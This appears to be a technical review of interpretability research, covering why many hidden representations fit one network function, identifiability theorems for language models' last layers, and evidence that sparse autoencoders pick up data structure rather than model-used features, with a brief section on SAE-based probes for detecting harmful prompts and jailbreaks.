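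Inserting a matrix can also change which axis has no effect on the output. Starting from $k = 1$, let $Q$ add the second coordinate to the first. The hidden layer becomes $(s + c,\; c)$ and the output becomes $y = h_1 - h_2$. Steering along the second unit's axis, which had no effect before, now changes the output. But turning a blue picture red now moves the activation by $(2, 2)$, which still doesn't change the output. Inserting $Q$ therefore preserves claims about the effect of colour's own displacement, but not claims about a fixed axis.

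ReLU networks allow fewer function-preserving changes than linear networks, because a nonlinear step sits between the two matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists several of them. One can reorder the units of a layer, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit with outgoing weights of zero. Adding such a unit can give a layer a direction for any feature that a single unit can compute.

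### How far the solutions of one task can differ

For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues worked out all the weights that minimise squared error on a training set. They assume the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Among these weights they distinguish four classes, according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

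| Class of solution | Also minimises | Similarities between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert^2$ | almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |

The last column refers to the representational similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. General solutions may give different outputs on inputs unlike the training data. All least-squares solutions compute the same function, but their similarity matrices can still differ almost without limit. In the two minimum-norm classes, the activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves all dot products but can change what each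 individual unit represents.

Braun and colleagues showed the extent of this freedom using a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly but produce hidden activations that form the shape of an elephant when plotted. In the minimum representation-norm solution, closely related items have similar representations, so the similarity matrix follows the hierarchy. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarity matrix also reflects accidental resemblances between the input vectors.

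This freedom makes the usual ways of comparing networks unreliable. One method, linear predictivity, fits a regression from one network's activations to another's and treats a good fit as evidence that the two process information similarly. In the toy example, both networks compute $s$, but the activations $(s, 0)$ predict only 10% of the variance of $(s, 3c)$, while the reverse prediction is perfect. A network that outputs colour could also have the hidden layer $(s, 3c)$, so the fit can be perfect even when the two networks compute different functions.

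Braun and colleagues saw both effects when they took networks on random walks through the solutions of a task. The quality of the prediction depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Correlations between the networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably when either network was a least-squares solution. They stayed constant when both were minimum-norm solutions, but were imperfect between the two minimum-norm classes even for the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start of a walk soon failed, although the network's output stayed the same. Refitting the decoder would recover whatever the output depends on, because the output of such a network is itself a linear readout of the hidden layer.

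### Pressures that restore a link

Good performance on new data does not narrow down the possible hidden layers. Braun and colleagues prove that the error on a second dataset depends only on the overall map $W_2 W_1$, which many different hidden layers can produce. Noise in the inputs adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert^2$, which favours least-squares solutions, but the hidden layers of those solutions are still almost unconstrained.

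Noise in the weights has a different effect, because it makes every unneeded activation a liability. Suppose each output weight of the toy network receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The output becomes $(1+\varepsilon_1)s + \varepsilon_2 kc$, and the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon_1 s + \varepsilon_2 kc)^2\big] = \sigma^2(1 + k^2).$$

The error at $k = 3$ is ten times the error at $k = 0$. Braun and colleagues prove that, for linear networks in general, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected loss when there is noise in both layers' weights. Weight decay similarly pushes $k$ towards zero, because the squared weights of the toy network add up to $2 + k^2$.

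Ordinary training may already contain such pressures, because gradient descent is often biased towards solutions with small norms. When Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits from small initial weights, its similarity matrix reflected the ten digit classes. But they could then alter the weights so that the activations for 1,024 training pictures together formed an image of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training picture. Other changes scrambled the similarity matrix while preserving the network's function exactly. Noise in the weights generally damaged the networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless units more than the original ones, in line with the linear theory.

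These pressures make a close link between function and representation more likely but don't guarantee it. The networks that Walker and colleagues trained on coloured clothing also went through ordinary training, yet their activations encoded colours that were irrelevant to the task.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues produced their elephants by searching for them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that had reached the same output in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws an image showing its output for every input on the grid. Each hidden unit's output can be drawn in the same way.

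One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and wiring of the networks that generated the images, and over many generations visitors arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into a layered architecture. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, and its skull looks identical to the original.

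The two networks are very different internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD network, this symmetry is absent from all 12 layers before the output, and the units show irregular patches. Changing one weight of the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas a one-weight change in the SGD network distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single concept, and entangled because those parts interfere with one another.

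The SGD network is unlikely to have the same tidy features in a simply rotated basis, as it would if someone had inserted a matrix $Q$. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the principal components of the activations and by moving all the weights in random directions. The SGD network remained disordered, and the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. These tests do not rule out that a linear probe could read a symmetric feature somewhere in the SGD network.

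The result also comes from a toy domain. Each network draws a single image, and the evolved skull had an unusual history in which symmetry emerged long before the face. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images and with ReLU networks, but they do not claim that SGD always leads to it. Their evidence about language models comes partly from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but that doesn't show whether one mechanism does all the counting because, as with the skulls, one shared mechanism or several separate ones could produce the correct output.

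### Which quantities belong to the function

If the hidden layer can change this much, a researcher needs a way to tell which statements about it are also about the function. Yao and colleagues propose checking how quantities behave under a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every activation $h$ into $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ but a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, so the angle between them depends on the coordinates. For example, let both be (1, 1), so that their cosine is 1, and let $A$ triple the second coordinate. The steering vector becomes (1, 3), the probe becomes (1, 1/3), and their cosine drops to 0.6. Their dot product, which is the amount by which steering by $v$ changes the probe's reading, is 2 in both cases. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works the same way in all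 coordinates, except the useless rule that sends every probe to zero. A useful conversion requires choosing an inner product, such as the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, and that choice is an additional assumption.

Their Proposition 4.1 applies the same idea to a network's weights. If a change of weights leaves the function intact but changes whether a claim about the activations is true, the claim is not about the function. This follows because anything that depends only on the function must stay the same when the function does. "Colour accounts for most of the variance" is true of the toy network at $k = 3$ and false at $k = 0$, so it describes the weights.

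Attention provides an example from real architectures. To decide how much information to copy from an earlier position, a transformer multiplies the activation at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q$, and the activation at the earlier position by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key $\kappa$. The attention weight depends on the dot product $q^\top\kappa$. Now replace $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$, for any invertible $\Lambda$. The change cancels:

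$$(\Lambda q)^\top(\Lambda^{-\top}\kappa) = q^\top \kappa.$$

Keys and queries can be transformed so that the angles between keys are very different but every attention weight and every output of the model stays the same. Suppose the keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and the query is (3, 2), whose dot products with them are 5 and 1. If we triple the first coordinate of each key and divide the query's first coordinate by three, the keys become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the query becomes (1, 2). The dot products are still 5 and 1, but the cosine of the angle between the keys has risen from 0 to 0.8.

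This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory in long texts by discarding keys on the basis of their cosine similarity to others. Two versions of a model that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different words. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method performs well. They object to explaining its performance by the geometry of the keys, and suggest measuring instead how much swapping two keys would change the attention scores,

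$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(q^\top(\kappa_1 - \kappa_2))^2\big],$$

which no choice of $\Lambda$ affects. Many current models encode a word's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its queries and keys. This limits $\Lambda$ to rotating and scaling each pair separately, but scaling the pairs by different amounts is still enough to change the cosines.

The matrix $\Lambda$ cancels inside the attention step and never reaches the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The example therefore gives no reason to doubt claims about angles in the residual stream, which matters for the LRH because researchers often probe and steer there.

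Another possible objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but they point out that this fact concerns the weights and the training run that produced them. To attribute the geometry to anything more general, researchers have to show that it recurs with other random seeds. They need this evidence to learn what computing a function requires, but not to monitor a single deployed model.

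### When the outputs do determine the directions

The strongest reply to all this comes from identifiability theory, which studies when a model's outputs determine its internal quantities. At the last layer of a language model, they very nearly do. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models of the form that Park and colleagues also use, $P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$, with final activations $\lambda(x)$ and word vectors $\gamma(y)$. Suppose a second model with activations $\lambda'$ and word vectors $\gamma'$ gives the same probabilities for every text and word. Comparing the log ratio of two words $a$ and $b$ in both models gives

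$$(\gamma(a) - \gamma(b))^\top \lambda(x) = (\gamma'(a) - \gamma'(b))^\top \lambda'(x).$$

If the last layer has $d$ units, choose $d$ pairs of words and collect their difference vectors as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^\top\lambda(x) = L'^\top\lambda'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$\lambda(x) = A\,\lambda'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}L'^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every text, so the two models differ only by a change of coordinates. This change keeps parallel displacements parallel and preserves which features a linear probe can read, but it can alter lengths and angles.

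The requirement that $L$ and $L'$ be invertible is the diversity condition. It takes at least $d + 1$ words, with vectors varied enough that their differences span the whole space. The toy network fails the condition because it has two hidden units and only one output computed from them. In the last layer of a model that meets the condition, every direction affects some output probability, though the effect may be tiny. This is because steering by $u$ changes the log odds between words $a$ and $b$ by $u^\top(\gamma(a) - \gamma(b))$, and when these differences span the space, no nonzero $u$ makes all the changes zero.

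Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have last layers of different widths. They prove that two models have the same output distribution exactly when the parts of their activations and word vectors that contribute to the dot products are related by invertible linear maps. The rest of each activation can differ between the models in any way, even nonlinearly. The toy network's colour coordinate belongs to this unconstrained part.

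They then ask which linear properties such models must share. Their central example is a relation between a text and a question about it. Let $x$ be "All roads lead to Rome" and let $q$ be "What is the written language?" A model represents the question linearly if its activation after reading both, $\lambda(xq)$, is an affine function of its activation after reading the text alone, at least within a subspace $\Gamma$ that matters for the possible answers:

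$$P_\Gamma\,\lambda(xq) = P_\Gamma\big(A_q\,\lambda(x) + a_q\big),$$

where $P_\Gamma$ projects onto $\Gamma$, and the matrix $A_q$ and the vector $a_q$ depend on the question but not on the text. When this holds and $\Gamma$ covers the differences between the candidate answers, a linear probe on $\lambda(x)$ can predict the model's answer before the model has seen the question.

Marconato and colleagues prove that models with the same output distribution either all have this property or all lack it. The theorem requires that $\Gamma$ and the directions $A_q$ depends on lie within the parts that contribute to the dot products. The diversity condition guarantees this. If differences between word vectors are parallel in one model, they are guaranteed to be parallel in the others only within the contributing part.

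This result counters the claim that a network's function does not constrain its directions. It explains why models with the same function would share linear features, but not why they have any, because it also allows for the case where none of them do. Marconato and colleagues leave the question of how linear properties emerge to future work.

### Which layers and models the theorems cover

These theorems, like those of Park and colleagues, apply only to the last layer and the word vectors. Lee and colleagues warn that using results about the last layer to justify claims about intermediate layers goes beyond what anyone has formally established. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) covers only the final representations because the existing identifiability results cover those. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives a first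 general result for arbitrary layers, including those of next-word predictors. But since the toy network's hidden layer can vary while its output stays fixed, any such result must either assume more than equal outputs or tolerate some variation in the hidden layer.

Real language models can easily meet the diversity condition. GPT-2, for instance, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces, far more than the number of units in its last layer. Exactly equal outputs are much harder to achieve. Two models would have equal outputs if both could represent the true distribution of text and training found the best weights, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that models can represent this distribution. A fixed number of units limits what a model can express, and the exponential gives every text a positive probability, although some texts never occur.

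Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost the same output distribution and still have last layers that no linear map relates. They measure the difference between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two are equal and gives little weight to improbable words. But the proof of Roeder and colleagues uses the log ratios of all words, including improbable ones. In the counterexample, both models assign increasing probability to the same word but rank the unlikely alternatives differently. As Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the word vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related activations and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed at about 0.001.

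Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed a similar rearrangement. The last layer of one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean correlation was 0.55, although the classifiers had nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. This is weaker evidence than the counterexample because the two classifiers didn't compute nearly the same function, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them. Each also had only two units in its last layer, which left little room to keep all related classes close together.

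Larger networks seem to come closer to what the theorems predict. In experiments with synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar outputs and last layers. Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers, which the theorem covers, were much more strongly linearly related than any of the three earlier layers they examined, for which it guarantees nothing.

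Researchers observe more linear structure than equal outputs would require. Marconato and colleagues note that plots of the main directions of variance often show parallel differences between related words or sentences. Large distortions in the free part of the activations would dominate these plots and hide the parallels, so the distortions must be small in the models studied so far. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the chosen width may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others. The preference for small norms that Braun and colleagues studied could be one such bias, but their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks.

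## How learned dictionaries pick up structure from the data instead of the network

Many sets of directions are compatible with the same function, so listing a network's features requires a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule in recent years has been to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and take the directions in its dictionary. But researchers train an SAE only on one layer's activations, which depend on the data as well as the weights. Critics suspect that many of the directions reflect regularities in the data that the network doesn't use.

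### What an SAE optimises

A standard SAE computes the strengths $z$ and the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ as follows:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = D z + b_d.$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$.

The dictionary typically has dozens of times as many directions as the layer has units. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the units' values and rebuild every activation perfectly. A common variant, the TopK SAE, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero.

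Neither version refers to the network's output. A researcher could record the activations, delete the later layers, and still train the same SAE.

This matters when the output doesn't depend on something that varies a lot. In the shape-and-colour network, where $h = (s, 3c)$ and $y = h_1$, a dictionary that captures only colour rebuilds the activation as $(0, 3c)$, with a squared error of 1. A dictionary that captures only shape rebuilds it as $(s, 0)$, with a squared error of 9. If there is room for only one of the two, the SAE's objective favours colour. But computing the output from $(0, 3c)$ makes every answer zero, while computing it from $(s, 0)$ leaves every answer unchanged.

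A defender of SAEs might reply that such cases are rare if the LRH is true. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, those directions should also give the shortest accurate description of the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic activations built to satisfy the hypothesis. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active directions.

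When all the directions were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more frequent than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. These were almost exclusively the most frequent directions, so whether a direction entered the dictionary depended largely on how often it occurred in the data.

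The test is demanding because 20 features are active at once and there are only 100 units. Garg and colleagues found that the number of units linear readouts need grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, and $20^2$ is four times 100. But the TopK SAE succeeded in the first version, so this crowding alone does not make the directions impossible to find.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

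The general objection is that SAEs are trained to find features of the activations, whereas most people who train them want features of the model. Features of the activations compactly describe the statistical structure of one layer. Features of the model are the variables that give the simplest description of the network's own computation.

A learned dictionary can contain structure that the network doesn't use, partly because activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers $x$ and $y$ and outputs their sum, and that $y = x^2$ for every input in the dataset. The activations then lie on a parabola, and an SAE may use many directions to represent its segments. The network doesn't use the relationship between $x$ and $y$, and would add them the same way if $y$ were not equal to $x^2$. Real datasets contain far more regularities than a finite network can learn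 to use, and many of them remain in the activations.

One reply to the objection is to test each direction by changing it and watching the output. Those who raise the objection accept that this gives some evidence. But it is often unclear how the output should change if the feature is genuine, and a direction close to a genuine feature may also pass the test. They also argue that if researchers need the later layers to tell which directions are genuine, the activations alone are not enough to identify them.

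A dictionary can also describe a structure that the network uses but divide it differently than the network does. Suppose the activations lie on a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 directions, each for one short segment. The network's later layers might rely on 100 directions, closely spaced where the computation needs precision and widely spaced elsewhere. The activations don't show where precision matters. GPT-2 small encodes a word's position in the text along a curve, and SAEs trained on the input to the model's first layer divide that curve into segments in this way.

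Defenders reply that such a dictionary still contains the right information, and that it can be useful to study a computation at several levels of detail. Critics answer that the raw units also contain this information, since their values describe the activation exactly and every feature that is a direction is a weighted sum of them. On this view, containing the information is not enough, because the whole purpose of a dictionary is to divide it up in the right way.

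The third difficulty concerns features that combine. Consider a layer with activation $h = (s, c)$, and suppose that later layers read shape and colour separately. A dictionary of four directions can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Directions | Strengths for a red square | Penalty $\lVert z \rVert_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
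| Combined | $(\pm 1, \pm 1)/\sqrt 2$ | $\sqrt 2$ | 1.41 |

The separate dictionary has directions for "square", "circle", "red" and "blue". The combined one has directions for "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", and training favors it because its penalty is lower. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't affect which penalty is lower, because it multiplies both equally. Training would favor the combined dictionary whether or not the later layers treat red squares as a category of their own, so the result gives no evidence about whether they do.

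SAEs do not always learn combinations instead of single features. If three features are active at once in each of two groups, representing them takes nine active directions with a dictionary of pairs, one feature from each group, but only six with a dictionary of single features. Proponents of the objection gave a counterexample of this kind themselves, but they add that the sparser dictionary may not be the one the network uses, since combined features might be more convenient for its later computation.

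Some defenders think the distinction matters less than it seems. Anyone who knows how "red square" and "red circle" affect the output can work out how "red" does, because every red picture is one or the other. In their view, a network has no human concepts to get right or wrong, and the aim is a translation that people can understand. This is reasonable for four kinds of picture, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties, and a list of their separate effects would hide the simple rule that produces them.

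Approximating a function can also produce variation in the activations that the network doesn't use. Suppose ten ReLU units approximate $x^2$ from a number $x$, and the output reads the result from one direction in their activations. The activations also vary in other directions as $x$ changes, and the activations alone don't show which direction the output uses. Defenders of SAEs reply that the directions an SAE finds here would still be active when the network computes $x^2$, and that studying later layers would reveal what those directions do together.

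Proponents concede that these arguments show only that activations can be misleading, not that they usually are. How often SAEs go wrong in these ways is an empirical question, and even a flawed dictionary may be a good place to start.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

If an SAE picks up structure from the data, it should find much of the same structure in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of three versions with random weights:

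- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept at the input and output.

The control used the trained model but gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the model could not tell which word it was reading.

They then scored 100 directions from each SAE for interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each direction from examples that activate it, then used the description to predict whether the words marked in other examples also activate it. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

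For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random versions were also broadly closer to each other than to the control in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations. In the smallest model, however, the random versions had noticeably lower interpretability scores than the trained one. Earlier work on single-layer transformers had also found that such scores separated trained from random networks well.

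The kinds of features did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. If $p_v$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

The entropy of a direction's responses across tokens is 0 if it responds to a single token and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, because many directions responded to only one token or a few.

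Random networks may have interpretable directions because their inputs already have sparse structure, which the networks preserve. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ records how strongly each word or simple property is present. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but leaves $z$ just as sparse. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinear steps may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which of these effects explains the results for language models.

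The experiment shows that a high interpretability score is no evidence that training produced a feature. The network may still use the feature, since even an untrained network computes a function. Heap and colleagues note that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple things an untrained network does, such as passing on the identity of a word.

### Features that return in every run

The 2026 follow-up *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a measure that separates trained from random networks much better. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They call a direction stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain a close match (a cosine of 0.7 or more) and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of the directions were stable and 10% unstable. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with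 random weights, the stable share fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds, although the SAEs could still get high interpretability scores.

Stable directions also matter more to the output. Removing unstable directions from the rebuilt activations barely affected GPT-2's prediction of the next word, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Removing stable directions did much more damage. The unstable ones tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments and punctuation.

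Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features remain the same when the random seed changes. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions from different runs lie in largely the same subspace, which the SAEs seem to divide up differently. They reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of the true directions lay in a shared plane. The SAEs repeatedly found the plane but rarely the same individual directions within it. This is a measurable example of the second difficulty above, that the activations alone don't determine one dictionary.

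A direction can be stable across runs even if the network doesn't use it. A direction that accounts for much of the variance will return in every run because it reduces the reconstruction error, whether or not the output depends on it. In the network with $h = (s, 3c)$, the colour directions would be among the most stable.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Heap and colleagues randomised the network, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They worked mainly with the language model Gemma-2-2B, freezing either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values and training the rest. In a milder version, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

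They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on four standard tests. For the editing test, they transferred some of the SAE's strengths from one city's name to another's, and checked whether the model then gave the new city's country while leaving other facts, such as the language, unchanged. The main results were close:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random constraints |
|---|---|---|
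| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The near-ties in reconstruction and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37°, and the learned part can be up to 0.6 times the direction's length. This leaves a lot of room for learning in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, where two random directions are almost perpendicular.

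SAEs with a fully frozen decoder or encoder did worse than the trained SAE on some tests. The variance explained fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. Editing scores were 0.57–0.62 with a frozen decoder and 0.63 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. But they were never more than 0.07 behind at predicting concepts, and in one setting a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of directions had an interpretability score above 0.7.

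Training therefore improves a dictionary, but the improvement barely shows in two of the four tests. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of directions, some will match any given concept by chance. Successful editing is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers learn which strengths to transfer, and a suitable combination of arbitrary directions can produce the desired change. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

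### Training on the effect on the output

A more direct remedy is to put the output into the objective. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues trained similar dictionaries in this way, but to get good results they had to train the model's own weights as well. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, then introduced end-to-end SAEs, which need no change to the model. (This is a different Braun from the one whose hidden layers drew elephants.) They insert the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ into the network, run the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and compare the resulting word probabilities $\hat y$ with the original ones $y$:

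$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The error in rebuilding $h$ no longer counts. For the network with $h = (s, 3c)$, this objective keeps shape and drops colour, since only shape affects the output.

This version has a weakness of its own. The inserted activation might produce the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally take. A second version therefore adds a penalty for changing the activations $a^{(k)}$ at the later layers:

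$$\frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ is a constant.

They trained all three kinds on GPT-2 small and compared SAEs that harmed its predictions by similar amounts:

| Training objective | Active directions per token | Directions in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
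|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about 2.5 times as many active directions as the one trained only on the output, and nearly twice as many as the one that also matched later layers. The SAE that also matched later layers scored at least as well as the standard SAE on automatic interpretability. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

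Some of the extra directions in the standard SAE made distinctions that are evident in text but may not matter much to the model. For example, it had separate directions for "by" in "led by", "goes by" and "posted by", while the end-to-end SAE's directions responded to "by" or "from" in many different contexts.

In the clearest case, from a later layer, Braun, Taylor and colleagues found a cluster containing 593 directions from the standard SAE but only two from the version that also matches later layers. These directions all pointed away from the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. To test whether this component mattered, the researchers replaced its value at every position except the first with a value from another text. This changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 components they tested.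 The standard SAE had learned hundreds of directions related to a quantity whose exact value hardly affected the output, much as the objective favours colour in the toy network.

But matching the output isn't enough to identify the features the network uses. SAEs trained only on the output changed the later activations considerably, and two runs with different seeds found quite different directions. The added penalty largely removed both problems, but it also trains the SAE to preserve whatever later layers contain, even if the network doesn't use it. A layer that only rotates its input would preserve the parabola from the earlier example, and an SAE trained to match that layer would still be penalized for leaving the parabola out.

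### Results on practical tasks

SAEs could still be useful despite these flaws. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs help to detect users' harmful intent. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE directions to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new kinds of prompt. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with different jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards).

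An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Classifiers based on a single SAE direction could not fit the training data. Classifiers based on about 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

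The SAEs had also lost relevant information. On familiar kinds of prompt, a linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals, but on new kinds it scored 0.048 lower. Further training on chat data reduced the second gap to 0.039. Harmful intent was linearly encoded in the layer, as the LRH would suggest, but the dictionary did not isolate it. The test measured only what a classifier can read from the activations, so it doesn't show whether Gemma uses either the probe's direction or the SAE's.

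SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a direction that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. The team corrected such differences before training the final classifiers, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues say that an SAE from one model could be used to check data intended for another, because the properties of interest belong to the data. This success therefore fits the critics' view that SAEs pick up structure from the data.

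The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, citing several disappointing results besides its own, but it did not conclude that SAEs are useless. Harmful intent may be a vague mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single direction for it. Smith and colleagues also mention a study at Anthropic in which SAE-based classifiers were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, apparently because they could combine evidence from the whole prompt.

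*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported similar results from a broader comparison. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve performance. Simpler methods were also about as good as SAEs at exposing faulty data. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about this work, acknowledges that some future form of SAE may be useful even if current ones are not.

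More recent work shows that SAEs can find directions a model uses when the question is narrow enough. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. After a phrase such as "the men in the park", removing the SAE features for plural nouns made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural verbs. Results were similar in two larger models. The features for singular nouns were less effective, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

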